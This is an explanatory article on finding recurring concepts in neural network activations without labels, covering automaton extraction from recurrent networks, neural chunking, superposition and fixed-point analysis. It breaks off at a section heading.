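# Finding Recurring Concepts in a Neural Network's Activity Without Labels

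## What does it mean to find concepts in a network's activity without labels?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a designer, sets the numbers that govern each step, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on examples. A trained network computes many other intermediate numbers as it runs. Anyone with access to the network can record all of them, but they come without labels explaining what they represent.

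Unsupervised concept discovery means searching recordings of a network's activity for recurring patterns, in the hope that some match things a person would recognise, such as a word, a grammatical category or a stage in a story. It is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs.

### The recordings

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a single list of numbers, the hidden state, which it rewrites at every step. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, trained a very small one, with 12 numbers in its hidden state, to predict the next letter in strings where ABCD turns up among runs of E. Write xₙ for the letter at step n, coded as a list of zeros with a single one in it, and hₙ for the hidden state. The network then computes

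hₙ = W (xₙ, hₙ₋₁) + b

oₙ = V (xₙ, hₙ) + c

where W and V are tables of weights, b and c are fixed offsets, and the brackets mean that one list is placed after the other. The hidden state starts at all zeros. A last function, the softmax, turns oₙ into a probability for each possible next letter. (Many recurrent networks also pass the hidden state through a nonlinear function; this one does not.) Whatever the network retains of earlier letters has to travel through hₙ₋₁, since the equations contain no other route from the past.

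A transformer, the design behind most large language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer rewrites every token's list, mixing in some information from the tokens before it, so there is one list per token per layer. LLaMA-3-8B, the openly available Meta model that Wu and colleagues studied most closely, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 320 lists and about 1.3 million numbers.

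In both designs, the list of numbers that one layer produces at one step or token is called an activation vector or hidden state. Each position in the list is a neuron. Stacking the vectors from one layer gives a table with M rows, one for each step or token, and d columns, one for each neuron. Here is a toy example with invented numbers, where M = 5 and d = 4.

| Row | Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
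|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | cheese | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | beat | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | the | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | cake | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The token column is only there to help the reader. A method that works without labels searches the four columns of numbers.

### Two different questions

A label is outside information that says which concept is present in an input. In the toy table, it would be another column, perhaps headed "food word", with a yes in rows 2 and 5. A researcher can use that column to find where the concept appears in the activity. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the labels, but averaging can also work. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary three-neuron model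 in which averaging the activations for cats in many contexts gives a direction for "cat", say (0.8, 0, 0.35).

Often a concept has no labels, sometimes because nobody knows the concept is there. In the small recurrent network, Wu and colleagues found one distinct state each for A, B, C and D but many for E, presumably because the network separates Es that occur in different contexts. No annotator would have thought to label each of those E states separately.

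A concept may also lack an agreed name or boundary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

Labeling also takes effort, especially for abstract concepts. A text search can find every "cheese", but to locate the activity that goes with one narrative script (go to a place that sells food, buy something, eat it, react), Wu and colleagues used 66 stories. They used 20 that follow the script and 13 that do not to locate the activity, and another 33 for testing.

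Without labels, the task is to find which patterns recur in the network's activity. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) includes both labelled and unlabelled approaches. One procedure builds a concept from anchor tokens that somebody has labelled. The other uses only the plus and minus signs of the recorded activations. It groups tokens with similar signs, discards groups with fewer than 8 members and treats each remaining group as a candidate concept. Unlike the labelled procedure, which is limited to concepts somebody has already listed, this one can find concepts nobody expected, but the groups have no names, so a person or another model has to work out what their members have in common.

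### Why activity should recur at all

The search makes sense only if a trained network's activity repeats when something in the data repeats. Under this premise, which Wu and colleagues call the reflection hypothesis, the path of a well-trained network's activity should "mirror the structure of its training data".

Wu and colleagues take the idea from the psychology of chunking. People break a scene or a stretch of speech into familiar pieces and perceive each piece as a whole. The sources they draw on include George Miller's 1956 article on the limits of human information processing, studies of perception in chess, and experiments in which eight-month-old infants picked up regularities in sequences after very little exposure. They reason that if a network's activity is as repetitive as the world it models, it should be possible to break that activity into familiar pieces too.

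Part of the hypothesis follows from the equations above. The output oₙ depends only on the current letter and the current hidden state. Suppose a sequence contains the words ABCD and CDAB among runs of E, as in one of the experiments by Wu and colleagues. E should follow the CD in ABCD, and A should follow the CD in CDAB. The current letter is D both times, so a network that predicts correctly must be in a different hidden state each time. Accurate prediction therefore requires a network to distinguish situations that have different continuations.

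It does not require two situations with the same continuation to share a state, and the many states for E suggest that they often don't. A search for recurring units relies on such situations sharing a state, and only evidence can support that part of the hypothesis.

There is some evidence that a network's activity repeats when a pattern in its input does. Wu and colleagues trained recurrent networks on three kinds of sequence: ABCD repeated without a break, ABCD scattered among Es, and ABCD among random Es, Fs and Gs. In all three cases, a visible pattern in the hidden states recurred whenever ABCD did. In LLaMA-3, two occurrences of "cheese" produced similar activity across the layers, even though they were split into tokens differently. Their activity was more similar to each other's than to the activity for "ingredient". These comparisons were made by eye, from plots of the first 5 neurons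 of the small networks and the first 50 of LLaMA-3's 4,096. Recurrence alone also does not show that training produced the pattern. The current input enters the hidden state directly, so the same letter will push even an untrained network towards similar states.

To turn the premise into something a computer can look for, Wu and colleagues define a chunk. Choose a subset C of the d neurons and take the mean activity m over that subset. An activation vector h belongs to the chunk if

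‖h_C − m_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

that is, if the squared distance between the vector and the mean, counted over the chosen neurons only and divided by d, stays within a threshold Δ. Geometrically this is a ball around the mean. In the toy table, let C be neurons 1 and 3 and average the rows for "cheese" and "cake", which gives a mean of (0.8, 0.5). Both rows lie at a squared distance of 0.01, or 0.0025 after division by 4. The other three rows all come out above 0.24. Any threshold in between puts the two food words inside and everything else outside, although "cheese" and "cake" differ widely on neurons 2 and 4. That is the reason for using a subset: a concept may fix the values of some neurons and leave the rest free to vary with context.

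The formula divides by d, the total number of neurons, even when C contains only a few of them, so the same Δ is far more permissive for a small subset than for a large one. Wu and colleagues describe a chunk as a region that the network revisits frequently, but the formula has no term for frequency, so one can draw a ball around any point, however rarely the network visits it.

### The forms a unit can take

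A chunk is one candidate for the recurring element in a network's activity, and other methods use different candidates. We call any such candidate a "unit".

The simplest candidate is a single neuron. In a language model, this usually means a neuron inside a layer's feed-forward block (the MLP), whose internal list of numbers is separate from the vector that the layer passes on. Early work, as Tigges and colleagues recount, found neurons that corresponded closely to recognisable concepts. Researchers then found neurons that did not fit this pattern. The most famous, in the image model InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings.

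The leading explanation became superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but three concepts can share them if their directions point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes these false readings. But when two concepts are active together at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts are sparse, so that two are seldom active at once.

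*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training, including triangles and pentagons, but cautioned that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a result that reading the concepts back out with a single linear map, whatever combination is active, requires a width that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active concepts.

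On this view, the natural unit is a direction in activation space. A vector is a mixture of several directions at various strengths, much as a colour is a mixture of red, green and blue. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to split a vector into a few of these directions, were developed from this idea.

A direction can be the right unit even without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists other ways a neuron can end up with several meanings. One is that the concept directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. If two concepts lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), they are at right angles and do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both concepts.

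In 2026 several groups argued again for single neurons as units of analysis. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron made two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on another about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. It looks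 polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

Researchers disagree about how far this overturns the older view. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture and that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The figures depend heavily on the tools and standards used. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning, though the network itself hasn't changed. If the optimists are right, much of the search for concepts is unnecessary, because the neurons are already there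 and only need describing.

Another kind of unit is a group of similar states. A simple grouping assigns each whole activation vector to one group. The vector for "cheese" might have components along directions for food, nouns and the start of a sentence, but it would still go into only one group. Chunks, as defined above, are groups with a stated boundary, but they can overlap when their balls are drawn over different subsets of neurons.

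All of these describe a single moment. A unit can also be a sequence over time, such as the four hidden states that a recurrent network passes through while it reads A, B, C and D. This is closer to what psychologists call a chunk. Singaravadivelan and Langley (2026), in *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks*, note that psychology has studied concepts, which describe categories, almost separately from chunks, which are familiar patterns of elements. The ball of Wu and colleagues resembles both, because it binds the values of several neurons into one pattern, and many different vectors count as instances of that pattern.

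### No answer key

When data has labels, researchers can routinely check a result by setting some labelled rows aside, predicting their labels and counting the mistakes. A search without labels cannot be checked this way, and the methods return results even when there is nothing to find. A standard clustering program set to find ten groups will return ten, whether the table holds a language model's activations or random numbers.

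Scores can be computed without labels, but they measure something narrower. *The Signs Were Always There* splits each discovered group in two, builds the concept from one half and tests whether it picks out the other half from among random words. A high score means that the group's members resemble one another. They were grouped because of that resemblance, so the grouping itself accounts for part of the score.

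*God Help Us* recounts that different teams reported different results when they mapped the concepts in the same model. A labelled test set could show which map was better at finding a given concept. Without one, researchers have to check their results by running the same search on data with the structure removed, repeating the search to see whether the same units return, or altering the activity and observing the effect on the output.

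## How are recurring states and sequences extracted from a small recurrent network?

Small recurrent networks are good for testing a search without labels because the researcher can write the rules that generate the training data, and so knows what the search should find. The oldest methods, from around 1990, look for an automaton in the network's activity.

### From hidden states to an automaton

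A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states. It starts in one state and reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol alone determine the next state. The automaton accepts the sequence if it ends in a state designated as accepting. For example, an automaton with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. A regular language is one that some finite automaton can recognise.

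A recurrent network also combines its current state with the next symbol to get a new state, but its hidden state can take a continuous range of values. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues trained small networks on strings that did and did not belong to a regular language, then used a clustering algorithm to extract the rules the networks had learned. They developed the approach further in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992).

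*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) summarises a common method for extracting an automaton from a recurrent network. The method divides the space of hidden states into regions, for example by clustering a large sample of them, and treats each region as one state of the automaton. Starting from the region that contains the network's initial hidden state, it feeds in each possible symbol and records a transition to the region where the new hidden state falls. It repeats this from every newly reached region until it finds no new ones. The network's output shows which regions are accepting.

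According to Giles and colleagues, the researcher has to assume only that the grammar is regular, and can extract it during training as well as afterwards. In many cases the extracted grammar classified unseen strings better than the network it came from. This is presumably because small errors in the network's hidden state build up over a long string, while an automaton has discrete states and doesn't accumulate such errors. The improvement is useful for recovering the grammar, but it also means that the automaton can differ from the network and may not show exactly what the network does.

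Theory also gives a reason to expect the recipe to work. Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton for that language (cited in Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026, *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*). Robust learning is a strong condition, since a network can give correct answers on every test string without meeting it.

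### Kolen's objection

In this recipe, the researcher decides where one region ends and the next begins. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that this decision can produce an automaton that isn't really in the network.

In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead groups hidden states that are close in activation space, and these can have different futures. Kolen demonstrated this with a three-unit network that runs without input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of its first unit. Kolen started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the whole region that the network visits. However small the clusters are, a network like this eventually sends members of the same cluster to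 different places. The extracted machine then appears to move between states at random, although the network is deterministic.

Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel, which an observer checks at regular intervals. An observer who divides the circle into left and right records runs such as rrrlll, where the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. Across wheels of many speeds, these runs form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because it would have to count the r's, however many there are. The language belongs to a more complex class, the context-free languages. If the observer divides the circle into three, the runs look like rrrccclll and the language belongs to the still more complex context-sensitive class, although the wheels have not changed. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite automaton.

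The wheel example is the weaker of the two, because its complexity comes from pooling wheels of many speeds, whereas extraction deals with one network at a time. The first example is harder to answer. Casey's theorem describes networks that don't have this problem, but a researcher with an unfamiliar network doesn't know whether the theorem applies to it. Wiles, Blair and Bodén also point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process. Clustering such a network's hidden states would still produce a finite automaton.

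In an early approach, Das and Mozer built an adaptive clustering step into the network itself, so that discrete states develop as it learns. This makes the states easier to find, but it doesn't help with a network that has already been trained.

### Using the network's answers to draw the boundaries

Weiss and colleagues used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, and did not fix the regions in advance. L\* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language, which they answered by running the string through the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails.

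Nobody has a practical way to answer the second kind exactly for a neural network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They compare the proposed automaton with a second, rougher one, which they get by dividing up the hidden states. At first this division has a single region that contains everything. When the two automata disagree about a string, the network's output on that string shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the rough one is wrong, then two hidden states with different futures have ended up in the same region, and a small classifier splits that region in two. (The very first split is more aggressive and cuts along about ten neurons at once, to stop the search from ending too early.)

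As a result, every state in the final automaton is there because some actual string required it. Two strings lead to the same state unless some continuation has shown that they need different ones, which is close to the definition of a state that Kolen said clustering ignored.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on languages with known answers. They first trained networks on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven small languages over 0 and 1 (one is all strings without 000). The method recovered each grammar in under two seconds. They then generated random ten-state automata over three letters and trained nine GRU networks on them, with hidden layers of 50 to 500 units. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. On average, the extracted automata agreed with the networks at least 99.8% of the time, even on strings of 1,000 letters.

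An older way to get regions is to divide each neuron's range in two. This worked poorly on the same networks, producing automata that often had over 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. They were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but that figure means little because even the smallest network had 2⁵⁰ possible regions. Each hidden state may have had a region to itself, and a division that groups almost no states together rarely makes mistakes.

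Clustering in advance also did worse than the query method. On networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, the query method extracted automata that were correct down to eight levels of nesting. The standard clustering algorithm k-means, with up to 100 clusters, extracted automata that were only approximately correct down to three levels. Another network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on both its training and test sets. The query method soon found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. For the same network, k-means returned an automaton that rejects every string.

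If a network has learned something complicated, extraction becomes very slow and the automaton very large. For the email network, extraction ran out of time after producing an automaton with 134 states and accuracy close to chance. Agreement between the two automata also doesn't prove that either matches the network.

The method of Weiss and colleagues has a further limitation for studying recurring activity. It uses regions of hidden states only to find counterexamples, while L\* builds the final automaton from the network's answers. The automaton's states therefore describe the network's behavior, and a state may not correspond to one compact region of activity.

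In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) arrange recorded runs of the network in a branching tree. They then merge states with similar hidden activity, but never merge an accepting state with a rejecting one. For networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars, the resulting automata had between one and four states and agreed with the networks on every test string. The researcher still has to choose how similar two states must be before merging them.

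Ginn and colleagues group hidden states with k-means, then split any cluster whose members respond differently to the same symbol. They used real language data, such as the inflected forms of words, and extracted transducers, which are automata that write output as they read. The extracted transducer was as accurate as an expert's handwritten one for Tajik (93.8%), but for Tagalog it reached only 38.3%, against the expert's 77.8%. Networks trained in the usual way, to accept or reject strings, did not develop well-separated hidden states on data this difficult, so Ginn and colleagues trained theirs to predict each output symbol and added a penalty that favours automaton-like behaviour. Clean clusters don't seem to form reliably on their own outside toy languages.

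### Watching states merge during training

A recurrent network can predict accurately even if two situations with the same future have different hidden states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied whether such situations come to share a hidden state anyway. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on the odd-or-even task described above, which they call streaming parity. The training data contained every string of up to 10 digits, and the trained network answered correctly on strings of up to 10,000 digits.

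An automaton was extracted from the network after each pass through the training data. Two strings' hidden states counted as the same automaton state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. At first there were few states, because the network's weights started small and its hidden states were all close together. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a different state for every string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to an existing state, which made the automaton finite. The error on long strings then dropped suddenly, at every length at once.

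Their explanation relies on continuity. Suppose that two strings need the same output and the network already gets one of them right. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so moving the second string's hidden state towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer. Training, which makes whatever small changes reduce the error, can therefore pull the two together. In a simplified mathematical model of such a pair, van Rossem and Saxe found that the two merge only if they need the same outputs after every continuation in the training data and, roughly,

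C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G reflects how small the initial weights are, and C is a constant that depends on the network's design. Because G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so long strings should merge more readily than short ones. More data and smaller initial weights should also help strings merge. The experimental results matched all three predictions. With too little data or large initial weights, the network stayed at the tree stage and did no better than chance on long strings.

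In all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, the two strings agreed on all future outputs. This is some of the most direct evidence that training can make activity recur when situations have the same future. Van Rossem and Saxe also found that the average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the pairs did not come within the fixed distance threshold just because all the hidden states had shrunk towards each other.

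However, many pairs that agreed on all future outputs never merged, so the final automaton had far more than the two states required. A standard algorithm that combines equivalent states reduced it to exactly two. A search based on closeness would have listed the redundant states as separate units, even though each was equivalent to one of those two.

Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results on tasks from randomly generated automata with up to seven states. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention matrix, the table of weights that determines how much each token draws on the others, showed clear merging, but the hidden states did not. With a much larger or smaller distance threshold, the state count stayed at either one or the maximum throughout training.

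### Discrete sequence chunking

An automaton describes single states and the transitions between them. Wu and colleagues developed a method for small networks, called discrete sequence chunking, to find units that can last for several steps, like a familiar phrase.

1. Run the trained network on a sequence and record the hidden state at every step.
2. Take each neuron separately, sort its recorded values into clusters and number the clusters.
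3. Replace every value with the number of its nearest cluster. A hidden state with 12 neurons becomes a string of 12 digits.
4. Start a vocabulary with all the different strings that occur. Find the pairs of entries that most often appear side by side and add each pair above a set frequency to the vocabulary as a new entry.
5. Rewrite the sequence with the larger vocabulary, then return to step 4. Stop when the vocabulary no longer changes.

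The last two steps are a well-known text compression technique that language model developers also use to decide how to split words into tokens.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the 12-unit network from the previous section, which they trained on ABCD alternating with runs of 1 to 20 Es. They published a lookup table with 16 strings and the letter that goes with each. These are eight of them:

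| Letter | Hidden state as a string |
|---|---|
| E | 032410212204 |
| E | 032010212204 |
| A | 221103343111 |
| B | 213211131132 |
| C | 144304324321 |
| D | 040322404444 |
| E | 300000000020 |
| E | 340432012022 |

The digits run from 0 to 4, so each neuron's values fell into five clusters. A, B, C and D have one string each, and the other 12 strings all belong to E. With this table, Wu and colleagues could read the current letter from the hidden state with perfect accuracy on test data. The current letter feeds directly into the hidden state, so this result is not very surprising. Swapping one state for another changes the letter that the network predicts, which is stronger evidence that these states matter.

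In a simplified example of the merging, the strings for A, B, C and D are a, b, c and d. The first round adds ab, bc and cd to the vocabulary because all three are frequent. Each abcd in the sequence then becomes ab followed by cd. This pair is also frequent, so the second round adds abcd, a single unit that covers four steps. The published procedure treats the most frequent string as background and excludes it from merging, but nothing else marks the end of a word. At least one E follows every ABCD. If the first E after D always has the same string, that string follows d as regularly as d follows c, so a chunk can extend past the end of the word.

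Differences in context may not be the only reason E has so many strings. The table appears to list the strings in the order in which they first occurred: some Es, then A, B, C and D, then more Es. If so, the seven E strings after D change by 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 and 3 digits from one to the next. The changes are large at first and then mostly small, as one would expect if the hidden state were settling towards a resting value, or fixed point, during each run of Es. The boundaries between clusters would then have cut one smooth movement into several "states". This is Kolen's problem again, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters per neuron.

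### Tests with known answers

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on sequences designed to require more states. One test placed the words CDAB, AB and ABCD among Es. As in the earlier example, the network has to distinguish the CD in ABCD from the CD in CDAB.

An earlier version of the work, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), gave a different explanation of the same test, that a trained network should distinguish the word AB from the AB at the start of ABCD. No network could do that if the words come in random order, because what comes before AB gives no clue to whether CD will follow. The later explanation makes more sense because AB comes before only one of the two CDs.

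Wu and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones over 10 runs. The trained networks had more distinct hidden states and a larger vocabulary of chunks, with or without the rare ones. A trained network's activity divided into about as many chunks as there were words in the sequence. The untrained networks' activity divided into fewer chunks, which means that it was more regular.

Recurring chunks appear even in a network that has learned nothing. The evidence for learning is that training increases their number, which fits the idea that the network needs extra states to keep contexts apart. But this evidence is indirect, because a network that carried irrelevant details of the past in its hidden state would also have more states. In the parity experiment, by contrast, the network generalised when the number of states went down. A more direct test would check whether D has a different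 string when it ends ABCD than when it comes in the middle of CDAB.

The vocabulary of chunks was also larger than the real vocabulary of the sequence. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network may have several patterns of activity for the same word, which would fit the redundant states in the parity network. They also suggest that the extra chunks may be an artefact of using too many clusters. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of clusters would help distinguish these explanations, because such an artefact should shrink as the clusters get coarser.

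Another test varied how deeply the words were nested. Wu and colleagues started with the letters A to D and repeatedly joined two existing words to make a new one, so later words could contain earlier ones. The letter E filled about 80% of the sequence. They trained separate networks on vocabularies of increasing depth and found that deeper vocabularies led to more and longer chunks.

The reflection hypothesis predicts this, but so do other explanations. Each joining step adds a word, so depth and vocabulary size increase together. Longer repeated words also mean longer repeated stretches of input, which could produce longer repeated stretches of activity even in an untrained network. A comparison with untrained networks at each depth would help test this.

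### Why the method doesn't scale

Wu and colleagues recommend discrete sequence chunking only for networks with few neurons, because clustering every neuron separately takes a lot of computation in larger ones. LLaMA-3-8B would need 4,096 clusterings per layer, or about 131,000 for all 32 layers.

A more basic difficulty, which faster computers would not solve, is that two hidden states count as the same only if all of their digits match. Suppose each neuron has a 99% chance of falling into the same cluster when a concept recurs, independently of the others. The whole string would then match 89% of the time with 12 neurons, but only about once in 10¹⁸ times with 4,096. Real neurons are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but in practice almost every token would still get its own string. No pair of strings would then occur often enough to merge, and the vocabulary would be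 little more than a list of the network's individual states.

The fine grid that Weiss and colleagues tested had the same weakness with only 50 dimensions. In a large network, a useful definition of "the same state" has to allow the activity of some neurons to differ. Defining a state as a ball around a mean allows this.

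## Can the recurring unit be a pattern of movement instead of a state?

Clustering compares hidden states by their position in activation space, but we can also look at how they move. A recurrent network computes its next hidden state, F(h, x), from its current state h and the input x. For a fixed input, each point h in the space has a fixed displacement, F(h, x) − h, like an arrow on a map of ocean currents. The recurring unit may therefore be a pattern of movement, since the same displacements apply whenever the network enters a given region under that input, even if no exact state ever repeats.

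In Wu and colleagues' 12-neuron network, for example, one resting point and the approach to it might replace the 12 strings for the letter E. While the input stays at E, the network's equation is linear in the hidden state, so it has exactly one resting point, except in special cases.

### Searching for points where the motion stops

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, look for hidden states that the network leaves unchanged, or nearly so. They do this by minimising

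q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

which is half the squared length of the arrow at h. (They wrote q for networks that run in continuous time, but the method also works for networks that run in steps.) If q is zero, h is a fixed point. If q is very small but not zero, h is a slow point, where the state drifts so little that it barely changes during a task. A single search finds only one such point, so they repeat it from many hidden states recorded while the network does its task.

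The next step is to find out what happens nearby. The Jacobian, J, is a table showing how much each number in the next hidden state changes when each number in the current one changes slightly. Close to a fixed point h\*,

hₙ − h\* ≈ J (hₙ₋₁ − h\*)

J multiplies a small displacement along certain directions, called eigenvectors, by a number called the eigenvalue. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's size is below 1, grows if it is above 1 and persists if it is close to 1. Complex eigenvalues add rotation. A fixed point is stable if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in size. If some are below and some above, it is a saddle, and nearby states approach it along some directions and move away along others.

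A simple example is a network with one neuron and the rule hₙ = tanh(2hₙ₋₁), where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. The Jacobian here is a single number, equal to 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at the outer points. Any positive state therefore moves toward 0.96 and any negative state toward −0.96, so the network can store one bit. If the weight is 1 instead of 2, the only fixed point is 0, but 0.1 is a slow point because a state there moves only to 0.0997 in one step.

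The search uses no labels, but it needs access to the network itself. Recordings are not enough because the search has to compute F at states the network may never have visited.

### The three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons to store three bits. Each of its three inputs is usually zero but occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on the matching input, regardless of the other two inputs. The network therefore has to be able to hold any of 2³ = 8 memories.

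They ran the search from 600 recorded states, with the inputs set to zero, and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and lay roughly at the corners of a cube. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. When the network started very close to a saddle, it moved to one of two memories, depending on which side it started from. The other two points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

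The saddles explain how the network switches. A pulse pushes the state away from its corner. If the push is too weak to carry it past the saddle, the state falls back. Otherwise, it continues to the next corner. Sussillo and Barak tested this for one switch by gradually increasing the pulse from 0 to 1. The state came closer to the saddle as the pulse grew, then crossed to the other corner.

Clustering the recorded states would probably find the eight memories, where the network spends most of its time, but miss the saddles, which it passes only briefly. A saddle would hardly count as a chunk if a chunk is defined as a region the network revisits often, yet it helps determine which memory comes next.

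Two other tasks had no discrete states to find. One network produced sine waves at any of 51 frequencies, and the search found a fixed point in the middle of each loop that the activity traced. The activity never came near these points, but the rotation frequency implied by the Jacobian there closely matched the output frequency. Another network had to report the average of the last two pulses it received, so it had to store two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that contained only two true fixed points, and any division of that sheet into clusters would be arbitrary.

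Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that researchers choose the speed threshold for slow points subjectively, and that linear approximations are invalid around points that aren't truly fixed. Sussillo and Barak's own test gives the second objection some support. They replaced the averaging network with a series of linear rules, each taken from the nearest slow point. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new value but 0.074 for moving the previous value into the older slot. Marraffa and colleagues instead fit a curve or surface that attracts nearby states, with an equation for the motion along it. A single curve was enough to reproduce the choices of a 100-neuron decision network.

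### Motion shared between networks and tasks

If fixed points reflect the task, networks trained separately on it should have similar ones. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-bit memory task. The networks varied in design, size, activation function and random starting weights. For each network, the researchers drew a graph with fixed points as nodes and links showing where the network went when it started near each point.

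These graphs were very similar across designs, but the shapes of the activity were not. By a standard measure of geometric similarity, a trained network could be closer to an untrained network of the same design than to a trained network of another design. This suggests that motion is a better basis for comparing networks than shape. However, the graphs agree partly because the comparison excluded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These made up less than 10% of the total.

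The same motion can also recur within one network. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on up to 15 tasks, with an input that indicated the current task. They define a dynamical motif as the motion around a set of fixed points that carries out a computation for a given input. In one task, the network sees a direction, stores it on a ring of fixed points through a delay, and then responds in that direction. During the delay, the ring lies in dimensions of the network's activity that don't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into dimensions that do.

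To check that this was one ring and not two, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from its "delay" value to its "respond" value in 20 small steps and searched for fixed points at each step. A ring was present throughout and moved smoothly. A method that groups states by position could easily have listed the "delay" ring and the "respond" ring as separate units.

They used the same procedure to compare tasks. Two tasks that required sorting directions into categories shared fixed points. Two tasks with little in common did not, because the relevant fixed point jumped partway between the two inputs. Sharing also appeared in much larger networks, so it was not just a way to save space. Setting the neurons associated with one motif to zero mainly harmed the tasks that used it. A network already trained on two tasks with the right motifs learned a third quickly when only the weights for the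 third task's input could change. Networks without one of the motifs learned it much more slowly or not at all.

The fixed-point search needs no labels, but much of this analysis relied on knowing which task the network was doing and which stage it had reached. There were sometimes hundreds of fixed points, and Driscoll and colleagues chose the relevant one by its closeness to the state at the end of a stage. They also note that a jump along one path between two inputs doesn't rule out a smooth path elsewhere, and that the method may not suit tasks whose input changes continuously. Text input changes with every token, and a standard transformer has no single function F that it applies repeatedly to one hidden state, so the search doesn't carry over directly to most language models.

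### The same task without the fixed points

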